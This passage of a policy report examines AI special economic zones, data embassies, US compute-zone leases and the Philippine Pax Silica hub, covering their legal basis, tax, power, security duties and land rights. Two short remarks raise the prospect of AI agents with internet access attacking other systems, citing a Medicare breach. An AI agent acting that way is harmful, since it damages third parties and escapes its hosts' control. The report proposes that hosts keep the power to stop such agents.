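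China takes a more territorial approach and has named 18 cities as AI pilot zones since 2019, offering money, energy, data infrastructure and favourable regulation. Officials prescribe each zone's specialities, and CSIS doubts this will produce as much innovation as a market would. Shenzhen, which can make some of its own laws as a special economic zone, went further in August 2022 by allowing fully driverless cars on designated roads. If such a car is at fault in a crash, the owner or manager pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect.

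**Moving or storing data** is the most unusual use of a zone, because what the zone mainly offers is a legal status. In March 2024 China let its free trade zones draw up lists of data that companies may send abroad only after a security review or another formal procedure. Companies in the zone can export all other data without these steps. Beijing's first list, published that August, covers AI training data. Provincial authorities must approve each zone's list, which limits how much a zone can relax the rules.

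A data embassy goes further by placing data under the law of another state. Estonia opened the first one, in Luxembourg, to keep copies of essential government records safe if an enemy attacked or occupied Estonia. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres remain under the law and courts of their home country, if Bahrain has approved that country. Saudi Arabia proposed a similar system in April 2025, which would give the strongest protection to data centres that a foreign government reserves for itself.

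A data embassy lets a country with few data centres of its own use computing power abroad without giving up legal control of its records. But the host still controls the electricity and the building, and legal immunity does not protect the site from physical attacks like those on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates. The customer should therefore keep the encryption keys and a second copy of its data elsewhere. If the site runs AI agents as well as storing files, those agents could attack others while under foreign control. The agreement should therefore allow the host to stop a system that is attacking others, even if the host may never read the data.

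### Purpose and legal basis

The government should first choose one main purpose for the zone and a way to measure it. If a zone promises jobs, exports, research and digital sovereignty at once, officials can always defend it by citing one of them when the others fail. If the aim is jobs, chip packaging is a better choice than a data centre. If local universities need computing power, the government should compare the cost of the zone with the cost of renting computing power.

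The next choice is how to create the zone:

- **A decree** is quick and easy to correct, but a later government can revoke it just as easily.
- **An act of parliament** takes longer, but the debate shows whether the opposition would keep the zone.
- **A constitutional amendment** can permit separate courts or local lawmaking, which an ordinary law often cannot.
- **A treaty with another state** gives a foreign partner the most security and is the hardest to change after a mistake.

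Most countries combine a general law with a decree for each zone. UNCTAD found at least 127 zone laws in 115 countries. The Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 50/2026* (2026) follows this model. It creates the AI zone in four short articles and gives the zone's projects the benefits that the general zone law already offers. The decree contains no AI-specific rules. This makes the zone easy to set up and leaves national safety rules in place, but investors will find nothing in it about testing models or handling data.

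A general law passed with opposition support is the best legal basis for an ordinary data centre or factory. It is harder to reverse suddenly than a decree, and it avoids the constitutional questions that a zone with its own courts would raise.

### How Honduras lost the legal basis for its zones

Honduras tried to give zones much more independence. In 2012 its Supreme Court struck down its first law on autonomous zones. Congress replaced four of the five judges in the constitutional chamber that December and passed a revised law in 2013. The new zones, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials, could have their own taxes, regulations, police and courts.

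Próspera, on the island of Roatán, became the best known of Honduras's special economic zones. Companies there could follow the regulations of an approved foreign country or propose their own. Critics said Honduras was giving up sovereignty, and nearby residents feared losing their land.

Xiomara Castro won the presidency of Honduras after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress voted unanimously in April 2022 to repeal the law that allowed them. Próspera's American investors argued that they had been promised 50 years of legal stability. They began an arbitration case under a trade agreement with the United States and claimed almost $11 billion, about two-thirds of the Honduran state budget that year.

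In August 2024, Honduras withdrew from the convention that established the arbitration centre, but withdrawal does not end a case that has already begun. In September 2024, the country's Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. In February 2025, the arbitrators rejected the government's argument that the investors should have gone to Honduran courts first, so the case could continue.

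The investors' zone was not secure despite the long guarantee, and repeal still left the government with problems to resolve. An AI campus would carry the same risk on a larger scale because its chips can cost billions of dollars. A government should not offer guarantees that depend on a disputed constitutional change. It should also agree in advance on what it will pay if it closes the zone early, for example the unrecovered cost of the buildings rather than decades of expected profit.

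### Rules that may vary, and rules that should not

A zone can safely vary a rule if the effects stay inside the boundary or the government can reverse them. Rules on tax, customs, building permits and foreign ownership mostly meet this test, and rules for driverless cars on designated roads meet it fairly well. Rules for AI agents with internet access do not, as the Medicare breach showed.

Criminal law, workers' basic rights and liability for harm should therefore apply in full. Any national duties to test frontier models, report incidents or admit inspectors should also apply in full. A regulator may let a company meet a safety rule in a new way, but the company should have to show that its method protects people at least as well.

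Under the Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 38/2025* (2025), national law applies in a zone unless the zone law or the decree creating that zone provides otherwise. This default is useful because anyone can look up the main exceptions. A zone that writes its own complete legal code gives investors more freedom but leaves more gaps for courts and regulators to fill.

The Omani law also protects investors in ways that do not require weaker safety rules. The state may not nationalise a company in a zone, and it must warn a company and hear its side before suspending its licence. The one exception an AI regulator needs is the power to stop a dangerous system at once and hear the company afterwards.

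### Regulator and courts

A zone authority can issue permits quickly because it knows the site and has one main task. Under the Omani law, for example, the authority has five working days to decide on a foreign worker's permit, and the permit counts as granted if it misses the deadline. That is reasonable for a technician's permit but would be dangerous for a safety approval, where a missed deadline may only mean that nobody has finished the tests.

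The authority also has a conflict of interest, since its success depends on attracting companies. A private operator has an even stronger reason to please its tenants. The zone authority should therefore handle land, construction and routine permits, while the national AI regulator remains responsible for safety. The World Bank found that a zone regulator's independence had little effect on growth, but it did not measure the effect on safety, which is the better reason to want an independent regulator.

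National courts are the simplest choice for disputes and have the most legitimacy with residents, but foreign investors may consider them slow or biased. A specialised commercial court, like the one in Dubai's financial centre, can offer hearings in English and judges with technical knowledge. Arbitration is private and its awards are easier to enforce abroad, so it suits contracts between a chip supplier, an operator and the state. Workers, neighbours and victims of a data leak never agreed to arbitration, so they should keep access to ordinary courts.

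### Tax, land and power

Oman exempts companies in its zones from income tax for ten years, and can renew the exemption twice for special activities. At the normal rate of 15%, a company with $10 million in annual profit would save $1.5 million a year, or $45 million over 30 years with both renewals. The largest AI companies may gain much less, because Oman has charged big multinationals a top-up tax since 2025 to bring their rate to 15%.

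A full tax exemption is attractive to a state with nothing else to offer, but the World Bank's results suggest that it rarely determines whether a zone succeeds. Exempting a data centre is particularly costly for the host, because data centres create few jobs and taxes are therefore one of the main ways the host can benefit. A deduction for spending on training or grid upgrades is better, because the company gets the relief only after it has spent the money. Customs relief on servers is easier to defend, since the equipment has to arrive before the site can earn anything.

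**Land** can be sold or leased. A sale brings in money at once and helps the buyer borrow from a bank, whereas a lease lets the state recover the site if the project stalls. Oman's law lets companies use land long-term without buying it, and cancels the licence of a company that does not start on time, though the company can ask for an extension. The threat of cancellation discourages investors from holding land they do not use. The government should settle existing residents' claims before it signs a lease. Unsettled claims can delay a project for years or lead to protests, as in the Philippines.

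**Power** is often the hardest part. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. The operator can pay for a grid connection, which is usually the cheapest option if the grid has spare capacity. It can also build its own power station, which protects other customers from shortages but may take longer and pollute more. A government can also subsidise the electricity. In the World Bank's data, subsidised utilities were more common among growing zones, but the link turned negative after the researchers accounted for other differences. The operator should at least pay the full cost of the connection, so that households do not pay for it through their bills.

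Oman's zone law allows a single approval to cover both the construction and operation of a strategic project. To qualify, a project must generally involve an investment of at least 10 million rials, about $26 million (Al Maashani, 2026, *RO10 million threshold for strategic projects*). Almost any large AI data centre would meet that threshold. Because the size of an investment is a poor measure of its public value, a zone could also require security measures in return for faster permits.

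### Oversight and end date

Few countries regularly check whether their zones work, according to UNCTAD, and even fewer have a procedure for dealing with failures. Oman's law requires companies to keep records for at least ten years and requires the authority to register their licences, benefits and penalties. It also requires an annual evaluation, but this duty appears in the chapter on free zones, and the AI zone is a special economic zone. The government could close this gap by ordering the same evaluation for special economic zones.

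An AI zone's annual report should state the tax forgone, the electricity used, the local share of the computing power and any security incidents. A national audit office is a better author than the zone authority. Companies can keep their designs and customer contracts secret, but a government cannot judge a tax break if its value is confidential.

An end date forces a government to decide whether a zone is still useful, but investors dislike uncertainty, so different benefits should end at different times. A land lease might last 30 years and a tax benefit ten, while a waiver of an AI rule should last no more than two, because the systems it was written for will soon be out of date. A review after five years would also be sensible, since zones tend to grow fastest at the start.

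Poland's zones show that an end date can work but may be postponed. Poland set up the zones to last 20 years and then extended them twice, eventually to the end of 2026. In 2018 it made similar tax benefits available throughout the country and set easier conditions for small firms. The zones had created 448,000 jobs by then, according to UNCTAD, but had put firms outside them at a disadvantage.

### Cheap learning or a race to weaker rules

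The best argument for zones is that a government can test a reform in one place before imposing it on everyone. China has done this the most. UNCTAD's *The Role of China's Pilot Free Trade Zones in Promoting Institutional Innovation* (2023), which the Chinese government funded, reports over 3,400 pilot reforms in 21 free trade zones and 302 innovations that China later adopted nationally. These figures, which come from China's Ministry of Commerce, show that the government used the zones to select policies, but not how well those policies worked or what the failed ones cost.

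There is a similar but smaller example for AI. China began a national programme for highly automated cars in November 2023, a little over a year after Shenzhen's law took effect. Other cities had also been testing such cars, so it is hard to tell how much the government learned from Shenzhen. It is too early to tell whether the EU's sandboxes produce better rules. Experiments are also cheap only if they are small. A sandbox needs a few experts and some test data, while a zone with its own power station and tax holiday may cost a great deal before it yields any useful lessons.

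The opposing fear is that states will weaken their rules to attract the same companies. Competition for investment is strong. In 2025, 104 countries adopted a record 229 policy measures on foreign investment, most of them favourable to investors, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). Growth in foreign investment came largely from a few very large projects, especially in AI infrastructure, so each developer can make many possible hosts compete for its project.

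So far, zones seem to compete for AI companies on tax, land, power and data more than on safety rules. Oman's decree waives no AI rule, China's provinces have to approve the data lists, and the EU keeps companies in its sandboxes liable for harm. The evidence is still thin, and many countries have no frontier AI rules that a zone could weaken. But Próspera attracted companies offering experimental gene therapies that American regulators had not approved, and a developer could look for a similar place to test AI agents.

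Zones are therefore worth using for experiments that a regulator can contain and stop, but not as a refuge from rules on frontier training. Any international agreement on frontier AI should explicitly cover special economic zones and data embassies, and inspectors should have the same access there as in the rest of the country.

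## Trading faster permits for stronger security

A government can make fast permits conditional on better security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed this exchange in early 2025. The US government would set up "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the companies would have to protect their models from the most capable foreign hackers. Five gigawatts was then about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters. It is now about five times the capacity of New Carlisle and equal to the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus.

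IFP argues that a market failure leads AI developers to spend less on security than the public would want. A developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not, and if someone steals its model, much of the harm falls on the public rather than on the company. IFP wants to make good security a sensible commercial decision by offering companies what they need most, quick access to power, in return.

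The exchange is voluntary, which is its main weakness. Companies that build elsewhere avoid the security requirements, and a thief needs only one poorly protected frontier model. The zones would therefore need to attract most leading developers.

### The powers and the duties

IFP would put one official in charge of the programme and have agencies search their land for suitable sites, such as old nuclear sites with grid connections. It would then use several existing laws to speed up construction.

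| Law | Use in a zone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Suppliers fill the zone's orders for turbines and transformers first | Other buyers wait longer |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | The government lends to power projects or promises to buy their output | Taxpayers share the risk |
| National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) | Agencies exempt low-impact steps from review and use emergency procedures for urgent projects | Less public scrutiny |
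| Endangered Species Act | The defence secretary exempts a project on national security grounds | Protected species may suffer |

The most aggressive idea is to use Title III, which lets the president act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks this might allow the government to waive environmental review and override local zoning. It concedes that this would break with current practice, because projects under the Act have gone through review so far. A lawsuit over such a waiver could easily take more time than the waiver saved.

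Exemptions for low-impact steps are a safer tool. They could let a federal lender pay for design work and early orders before the full review is complete, while laws such as the Clean Water Act would still apply. Over 99.5% of federal highway projects used such exemptions in 2022.

The security duties would cover staff, hardware, networks and suppliers. IFP lists existing American standards as a baseline, including FedRAMP High, which the Biden administration also used in its chip export rules. IFP admits that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so the government would also help directly with background checks, tests by its own hackers and protection for equipment shipments. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by IFP's Tim Fist, also offers faster permits in exchange for stronger security. These duties address theft and sabotage,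 but would do little about a model that is dangerous even when only its owner uses it.

### Why cheap power cannot pay for security

IFP's cost figures show what the government would have to offer. Building a data centre cost about $45,000 for each H100 chip, and IFP spreads this over four years:

capital cost per year = $45,000 ÷ 4 = $11,250

The chip draws up to 700 watts. IFP assumes that it runs at 80% of that, that cooling and other equipment add a quarter, and that electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

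power cost per year = 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552

That is about 5% of the capital cost. Suppose strong security added 10% to the capital cost, though the true figure depends on how capable an attacker the site has to keep out. Security would then cost $1,125 per chip each year, about twice the power bill, so even free electricity would offset only about half of it.

A chip that sits in a warehouse waiting for power loses about $940 of its value each month ($11,250 ÷ 12). The extra security would cost $4,500 per chip over four years, so permits that came five months sooner would pay for it. A developer that orders its chips only once the site is ready would instead gain from earlier revenue and a better position against its rivals.

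If security checks on staff and equipment delayed the opening by five months, the developer would gain no time from the faster permit and would still have to pay for the security. The government therefore has to provide enough inspectors and vetting officers to prevent such delays.

### From one executive order to the next

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) summarises an order that President Biden issued on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order directed the Energy and Defense Departments to lease federal land for six frontier data centres, with permits by the end of 2025 and full operation by the end of 2027. Developers would have had to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power, follow federal security standards, and sign an agreement with the Commerce Department on evaluating the models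 at the site for national security risks.

IFP criticised the order for offering too little help with permits, ruling out gas and asking for too little security. President Trump revoked it in July 2025 and issued a new order, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure". The new order directed agencies to speed up reviews and open federal land to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and it dropped the list of required lease terms. IFP therefore got what it wanted on permits and gas, but the duties that developers were supposed to accept in return became weaker.

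The contrast is clearest in the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invited companies to bid for leases on land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A signed lease could be stricter or more lenient than the request.

| | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge invitation, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards set by federal agencies | A plan written by the bidder and refined with the department |
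| Model evaluations | Agreement with the Commerce Department | None in the general lease requirements |
| Ownership | Reports on investors, with power to exclude some | Majority American ownership, with checks for foreign influence |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | Any source, with new generation encouraged |

Some real security requirements remain at Oak Ridge. The plan must cover cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, and the department can review security throughout the lease, demand changes and end the lease if a serious risk remains. Tenants must report changes in foreign ownership within 15 business days.

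But the invitation doesn't specify what level of attacker the site must withstand. The security plan is one of 17 parts of a project plan, which is in the least important group of selection criteria. The developer's finances and what it would pay the government count for most. A bidder with a mediocre security plan and a generous offer could therefore win. Building on federal land adds little protection either, since the part of Oak Ridge reserved for data centres lies outside the national laboratory's fence.

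The loss of the evaluation duty matters because the June 2026 executive order on frontier models only invites developers to let the government test their models before release. A lease could have made such tests compulsory for any model trained or run on federal land.

### The sites by December 2026

The Department of Energy's *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* first identified 16 possible sites. By September 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, the department had chosen four: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The largest project is at a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio.

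| Site | Plan | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 gigawatts, built by SB Energy and mostly leased to OpenAI | Groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts, built by Brookfield | Partnership announced in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Data centre with 2 gigawatts of its own generation | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
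| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres on offer | Department not accepting proposals as of August 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Up to 100,000 acres on offer | Applications invited in September 2025 |

The Ohio figures come from Forster's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026), and the Kentucky figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) covers South Carolina. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department has shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky. The Idaho acreage comes from the law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*.

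Only the Ohio campus reaches IFP's minimum of 5 gigawatts, and much of it may not stand on federal land. The developer's permit applications identified just over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports further filings in October for data centres and gas generation on the surrounding land. A security duty in a federal lease would not automatically apply to a building on neighbouring private land, even if that building belonged to the same campus and ran the same models.

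Terms may also differ between sites. SB Energy is a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, so it apparently would have failed the ownership test at Oak Ridge. The exception may be harmless, since Japan is a close ally, but it means outsiders cannot assume that the Oak Ridge conditions apply in Ohio. The department's announcement on Paducah mentions jobs, power and electricity bills but no security duties, though the lease may contain some.

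None of these projects will meet the January order's 2027 deadline. Private developers have moved faster, and New Carlisle already has over a gigawatt of capacity without a federal lease. Building on federal land adds a step, because the lease requires an environmental review under NEPA that many private projects can avoid. Developers have little reason to accept stricter duties if the government cannot offer them a faster route than they already have.

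### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of its fusion research. By January 2026 the government had added zones in North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. It asked applicants for sites that could have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, a tenth of IFP's minimum. The zones get help with planning and grid connections, and some are due to get cheaper electricity.

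The planned discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. An H100 uses about 6.1 megawatt-hours a year on IFP's assumptions, so the discount is worth up to roughly £150 per chip each year, less than 2% of the annual capital cost. It may persuade a developer to choose Scotland over London, where the grid is more crowded, but it would not pay for much security.

Britain has mostly kept security separate from the zones. A cyber security bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would require data centres across the country to manage risks and give a first notice of serious incidents within 24 hours. Developers could not avoid a national law by building just outside a zone. But a law for all data centres will probably set a lower standard than a site with frontier model weights needs, so Britain could still add stricter conditions in its zones.

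### Objections to the exchange

Local residents may lose their say. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a summary for environmental journalists, says officials are using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition. IFP also recommends federal land because local control is limited there, and suggests using secrecy rules to keep environmental documents from opponents who might sue. The secrecy proposal goes too far, because the government has good reason to hide a data centre's network design but not how much a gas plant will pollute.

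Supporters can reply that the old nuclear sites are already industrial and that their neighbours want work. Local governments also keep some bargaining power, at least over taxes. In November 2026 Pike County (2026) put its proposed terms for the Ohio campus up for public comment. Each building would be fully exempt from property tax for 15 years, and the company would pay $1.5 billion in return if it built all 17. It would owe $120 million of this by September 2029, whether or not any building was running.

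**Electricity bills** are a second concern, because data centres compete with households for power and may require expensive new lines. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for all grid upgrades in Ohio. In Kentucky, the developers promise more generation and storage than the campus needs. Companies can probably afford such promises, since by IFP's figures even a doubled power bill would raise a chip's annual cost by less than 5%.

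But the first 800 megawatts in Ohio will come mainly from the existing grid, before the new plants are ready. Priority orders could also raise bills elsewhere. One large manufacturer of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so supplying a zone first makes another region wait for its turbine.

The new plants will also produce large emissions. SB Energy plans more than 9 gigawatts of gas generation. Running 9 gigawatts all year at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for an efficient plant, would emit about 32 million tonnes. IFP accepts gas as a short-term solution and hopes that advanced geothermal power will replace it. It calculates that 5 gigawatts of geothermal power would take 1,500 wells, far fewer than the oil and gas industry drills in five years. However, developers had not yet proven the technology at that scale when IFP wrote, and a gas plant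 takes up to 20 years to pay for itself, so its owners will want to keep it running.

The most serious objection is that the security duties will disappear once the permits are granted. The history of the two orders supports this objection, because the evaluation duty ended before any developer had to comply. A signed lease is harder to change than an executive order, and the Oak Ridge terms would let the department end a lease. But a government that had promoted a $100 billion campus would be unlikely to close it over a failed security test, and the developer would know this.

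### Terms that would make the exchange real

Pike County's proposal is a good model for security duties, because its payments have amounts, dates and triggers. A federal lease could use the same approach:

- **A named standard.** The lease states which attackers each building must withstand, for example level 4 on RAND's scale before a company's leading model runs there, and level 5 before anyone trains its successor.
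- **Power in stages.** The first few hundred megawatts come with the permit, and each later stage only after government hackers have tested the site and the operator has fixed what they found.
- **A security bond.** The Oak Ridge invitation already requires money to be set aside for clearing the site at the end of the lease. A similar bond for security would let the government impose a fine that it could credibly collect, without closing the campus.
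- **Duties for everyone involved.** In Ohio, SB Energy will own and operate the buildings and OpenAI will hold the models. Both have to sign, and the duties have to cover the whole campus, including the private land.
- **Model evaluations.** The lease itself requires them, so that they do not depend on an order that the next president can revoke.
- **Published results.** The public learns whether each building passed and when, but not which weaknesses the testers found.

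OpenAI has promised an annual report on its commitments in Ohio, including those on local hiring, water, energy and community investment. Adding the result of each security test would cost little and would let residents and Congress see whether the company is keeping its side of the exchange.

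## Judging a zone in practice: the New Clark City hub in the Philippines

On 16 April 2026 the United States and the Philippines announced the first Economic Security Zone under Pax Silica, which the Philippines joined the same month. The site covers 4,000 acres (about 1,619 hectares) of New Clark City, a state-led development north of Manila on the land of a former US military base. Construction has not begun. The two governments have not signed the framework agreement that would set the zone's terms, so the Philippine government can still change most of the plan.

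### What each government wants

The United States wants a secure and predictable place outside China where allied companies can make parts for AI supply chains. The Philippines wants jobs, full sovereignty over the site and a move into more valuable work, according to Munoz (2026) in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance*.

The Philippines already has a chip industry, but 73% of its semiconductor manufacturing services specialise in assembly, testing and packaging, according to *Pax Silica for Pax Filipina* (Ramesh and Gamboa, 2026). This stage employs the most people and adds the least value, while design and research do the opposite. The Peterson Institute, an American think tank, believes the zone could help the country move up the supply chain, according to Manila Bulletin's *Luzon economic security zone could lift Philippines up supply chain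 ladder* (2026). Munoz thinks research and design are still decades away. Advanced packaging, which is scarce worldwide, looks like a more realistic goal for the next few years.

Minerals are the other attraction. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that American law is phasing out minerals from non-allied countries in defence supply chains over five years. Contractors need years to approve a new supplier, so they are choosing now. The institute thinks the Philippines can offer minerals free of Chinese involvement more credibly than its neighbours. Chinese ties limit that advantage, however. A Chinese state company owns 40% of the operator of the national grid, and in 2018 the authority that manages New Clark City signed a memorandum for a Philippines-China industrial park in the same city.

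### The dispute over jurisdiction

The Wall Street Journal reported on the day of the announcement that the United States would administer the hub, according to Stratfor's *Philippines, U.S.: Washington and Manila To Launch Strategic Manufacturing Push in Luzon* (2026). According to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity*, the Journal described a zone under US common law where American personnel would have diplomatic immunity.

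Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, visited the site on 18 May. Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026) says he indicated that the two sides could negotiate about treating the hub as diplomatic property, like an embassy. In the remark it quotes, however, he mentions only "the best way to enhance investor protections in the hub". Munoz writes that Helberg later disputed such reports as taken out of context.

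Joshua Bingcang, head of the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the state body in charge of the land, was much clearer. In *U.S. Pax Silica AI hub in Tarlac to operate under PH laws*, Campued quotes him as saying during the visit, "That's their request but we did not agree to that." Bingcang represented the Philippine side in the talks, so Washington probably did ask for immunity in some form.

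The refusal was sound. Newswav's *Legal and sovereignty questions* explains that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects diplomats and their missions, and does not support immunity for a large commercial zone. The Philippine constitution also allows foreign military bases, troops or facilities only under a treaty that the Senate has approved. A commercial zone may fall outside that rule, but opponents could take the question to court, and investors could lose their guarantee, as investors in Honduras did.

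The United States doesn't need jurisdiction over the land to protect its technology. US export controls apply to American chips wherever they go, and a lease can include security duties and an arbitration clause. Immunity would mainly have shielded investors from Philippine courts and regulators. The Manila Bulletin editorial *High price of certainty in New Clark City* (2026) calls the American demands extreme but says they show how much work the Philippines has to do to attract leading technology companies. A specialised commercial court would address that concern with a much smaller concession.

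For now the hub comes under ordinary Philippine law. BusinessWorld's *BCDA rejects US jurisdiction claims on AI hub* reports that Bingcang cited the Investors' Lease Act and the law that created the BCDA, and that he said the Department of Justice had confirmed this. Since September 2025 the lease act has let foreign investors lease land for up to 99 years. But Baker McKenzie's *Philippines* describes this as a rule for private land, and the BCDA calls the site public. The framework agreement should explain how the act applies to the site before anyone signs a 99-year lease.

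### Lease, tenants and an unsigned agreement

The BCDA has offered two rent-free years for planning, and Helberg gave the two governments the same two years to agree on terms. The Daily Tribune (2026) reports that the BCDA made the offer on 9 April as an "unconditional in-kind contribution". Manila gives up little by waiving two years' rent on undeveloped land, but it could have asked for something in return, such as a date by which investors must present their plans.

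At a Senate hearing on 14 August, officials admitted that foreign investors had not yet submitted a development plan. Bingcang said the state would provide only the land and private investors would pay for the facilities, including power and water, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026).

About 30 companies have expressed interest, and the BCDA hopes to attract Nvidia, Apple and TSMC, according to The Filipino Post's *Manila’s High-Tech Plans Spark Land Rights Battle* (2026). Confidentiality agreements keep many details secret. Twelve American companies joined Helberg's visit in May, but Munoz thinks most of the companies involved are years away from moving production abroad. He sees more immediate promise in Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, whose chairman also took part. Foxconn's main business is high-volume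 assembly, which the Philippines hopes to move beyond.

Officials have given very different figures for jobs:

| Claim | Jobs | Jobs per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| BCDA | Over 130,000 | 80 |
| Figure in The Filipino Post | Up to 190,000 | 117 |
| Philippine ambassador to Washington | Up to 300,000 | 185 |

*Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) cites a government statement for the first figure. *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos* (Oliquino, 2026) reports that the ambassador expected his 300,000 jobs by 2027. In August, *Pax Silica AI樞紐預計3至5年內啟動開發 首期佔地500公頃* (菲律宾商报, 2026) reported that development would start only in three to five years, with a first phase of 500 hectares. If so, the ambassador's date cannot be right. None of the figures is very informative until the government knows whether the tenants will run factories or data centres.

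In July the government aimed to sign the framework in November (Silvestre, 2026, *Gov’t pushes Pax Silica as Marcos Jr. puts project at center*). President Trump came to Manila that month, but President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said the hub was not on the agenda (Docot, 2026, *Marcos*). Trade officials still hope to sign by the end of the year. The draft remains unpublished. Opponents want to see every provision on territorial control, jurisdiction, regulatory exemptions, tax and security (Rosete, 2026, *‘Make Pax Silica deal public’*). Their request is reasonable because publishing these provisions would not require the BCDA to reveal any company's business plans.

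### Electricity and water

The hub is expected to need 5,000 megawatts, as much as the full campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Peak demand on the whole Luzon grid, which includes Manila, is roughly 13,000 to 14,000 megawatts, so the hub would add 36–38%. Munoz puts the Philippine industrial rate at 14.74 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 10.93 in Vietnam. If the hub drew its full load all year:

electricity used = 5,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours

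extra cost compared with Vietnam = 43.8 billion × $0.0381 ≈ $1.7 billion a year

This is an upper estimate, because factories rarely run at full load all year. Senator Imee Marcos, the president's sister, gave a lower figure of about 3,000 megawatts in a budget debate on 25 November, according to *BCDA Faces Scrutiny Over Lack of Funding for Pax Silica Relocation* (Oliquino, 2026). That would still be more than a fifth of Luzon's peak demand, and the electricity would cost about $1 billion more a year than in Vietnam.

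Expensive power would hurt some tenants more than others. By IFP's figures, running an H100 chip would cost about $230 a year more in the Philippines than in Vietnam, which is only 2% of the chip's annual capital cost. A mineral refinery uses far more electricity relative to the value of what it sells, so the higher price would hurt it much more. High power prices therefore favour data centres, which bring the fewest jobs.

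The BCDA plans to generate power on site or buy it through special partnerships, so that the hub does not cause blackouts elsewhere. It is working with the Saudi company Acwa on a 500-megawatt solar plant with storage. If the panels produce a fifth of their capacity on average, which is typical of a sunny site, they would cover about 2% of a 5,000-megawatt load. An American company is also studying a liquefied gas project. Gas could supply the hub around the clock, but the price of its power would then depend on fuel markets that the recent Middle East conflict disrupted.

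China's State Grid Corporation owns 40% of the grid operator, which is another reason for the hub to have a separate power supply. Power readings can reveal AI training, so American tenants will not want a partly Chinese-owned company to meter their electricity. The minority stake does not by itself let Beijing switch off the hub.

Water has received less attention than electricity. Senator Marcos said the hub could need 65 to 90 million litres a day, and the country faces a severe El Niño that may last into the first half of 2027. The Center for Environmental Concerns' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) argues that checking each plant inside the zone is not enough, because mines, power lines and waste sites elsewhere would add to the damage. The group also opposes the project on political grounds, but its request for a cumulative assessment is sensible, because factories that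 each comply with their permits can still drain a river together.

### The people on the land

The Aeta, an Indigenous people of Luzon, have sought legal recognition of their territory here since 1994, but the government has yet to approve their claim. The BCDA replies that the site is public land outside the recognised ancestral domains. The state's 32-year delay in deciding the claim weakens that argument, as does Philippine law, which gives Indigenous communities rights to ancestral land even when they have no formal title to it.

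Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026) warns that the hub will displace hundreds of Indigenous people and farmers. The group's researchers visited in October and interviewed 11 residents, according to The Filipino Post. They reported that about 200 Aeta in 40 homes might have to move three kilometres away, far from the streams they depend on. Families had heard that their new houses might measure only 30 square metres. Eleven interviews cannot show what everyone in the area wants, but the findings fit earlier complaints. In 2019 an Aeta community reportedly received a seven-day eviction notice, and the BCDA denied planning any "forcible demolition" (San Juan, *BCDA on Aeta eviction notice*, 2019).

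Farmers told Human Rights Watch about offers of 300,000 pesos a hectare, about $4,700. "Money is temporary; land is forever," one of them said. The Diplomat's *Philippines Smart City Threatens Tribal Displacement* (2020) put the offer at $5,900, which was also about 300,000 pesos at the exchange rate then. The BCDA seems not to have raised its offer in almost seven years, despite inflation.

It is also unclear how many families would have to move. The BCDA now counts 198, but it told an earlier Senate hearing there were 400, and other reports say 1,000. The agency plans to start relocation in 2027 but has no dedicated budget for it. The money would have to come from a fund of 322 million pesos (about $5 million) that covers all its projects. If the hub got the whole fund, 198 families would receive about $25,000 each, but 1,000 families would receive only about $5,000 each.

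Senator Marcos said residents had already received eviction notices, quitclaims and waivers. The BCDA denied forcing anyone to sign. It promised that no resident would have to leave, and that nobody would clear farmland, until it had secured the relocation money. This promise is useful, but it does not require the residents' agreement.

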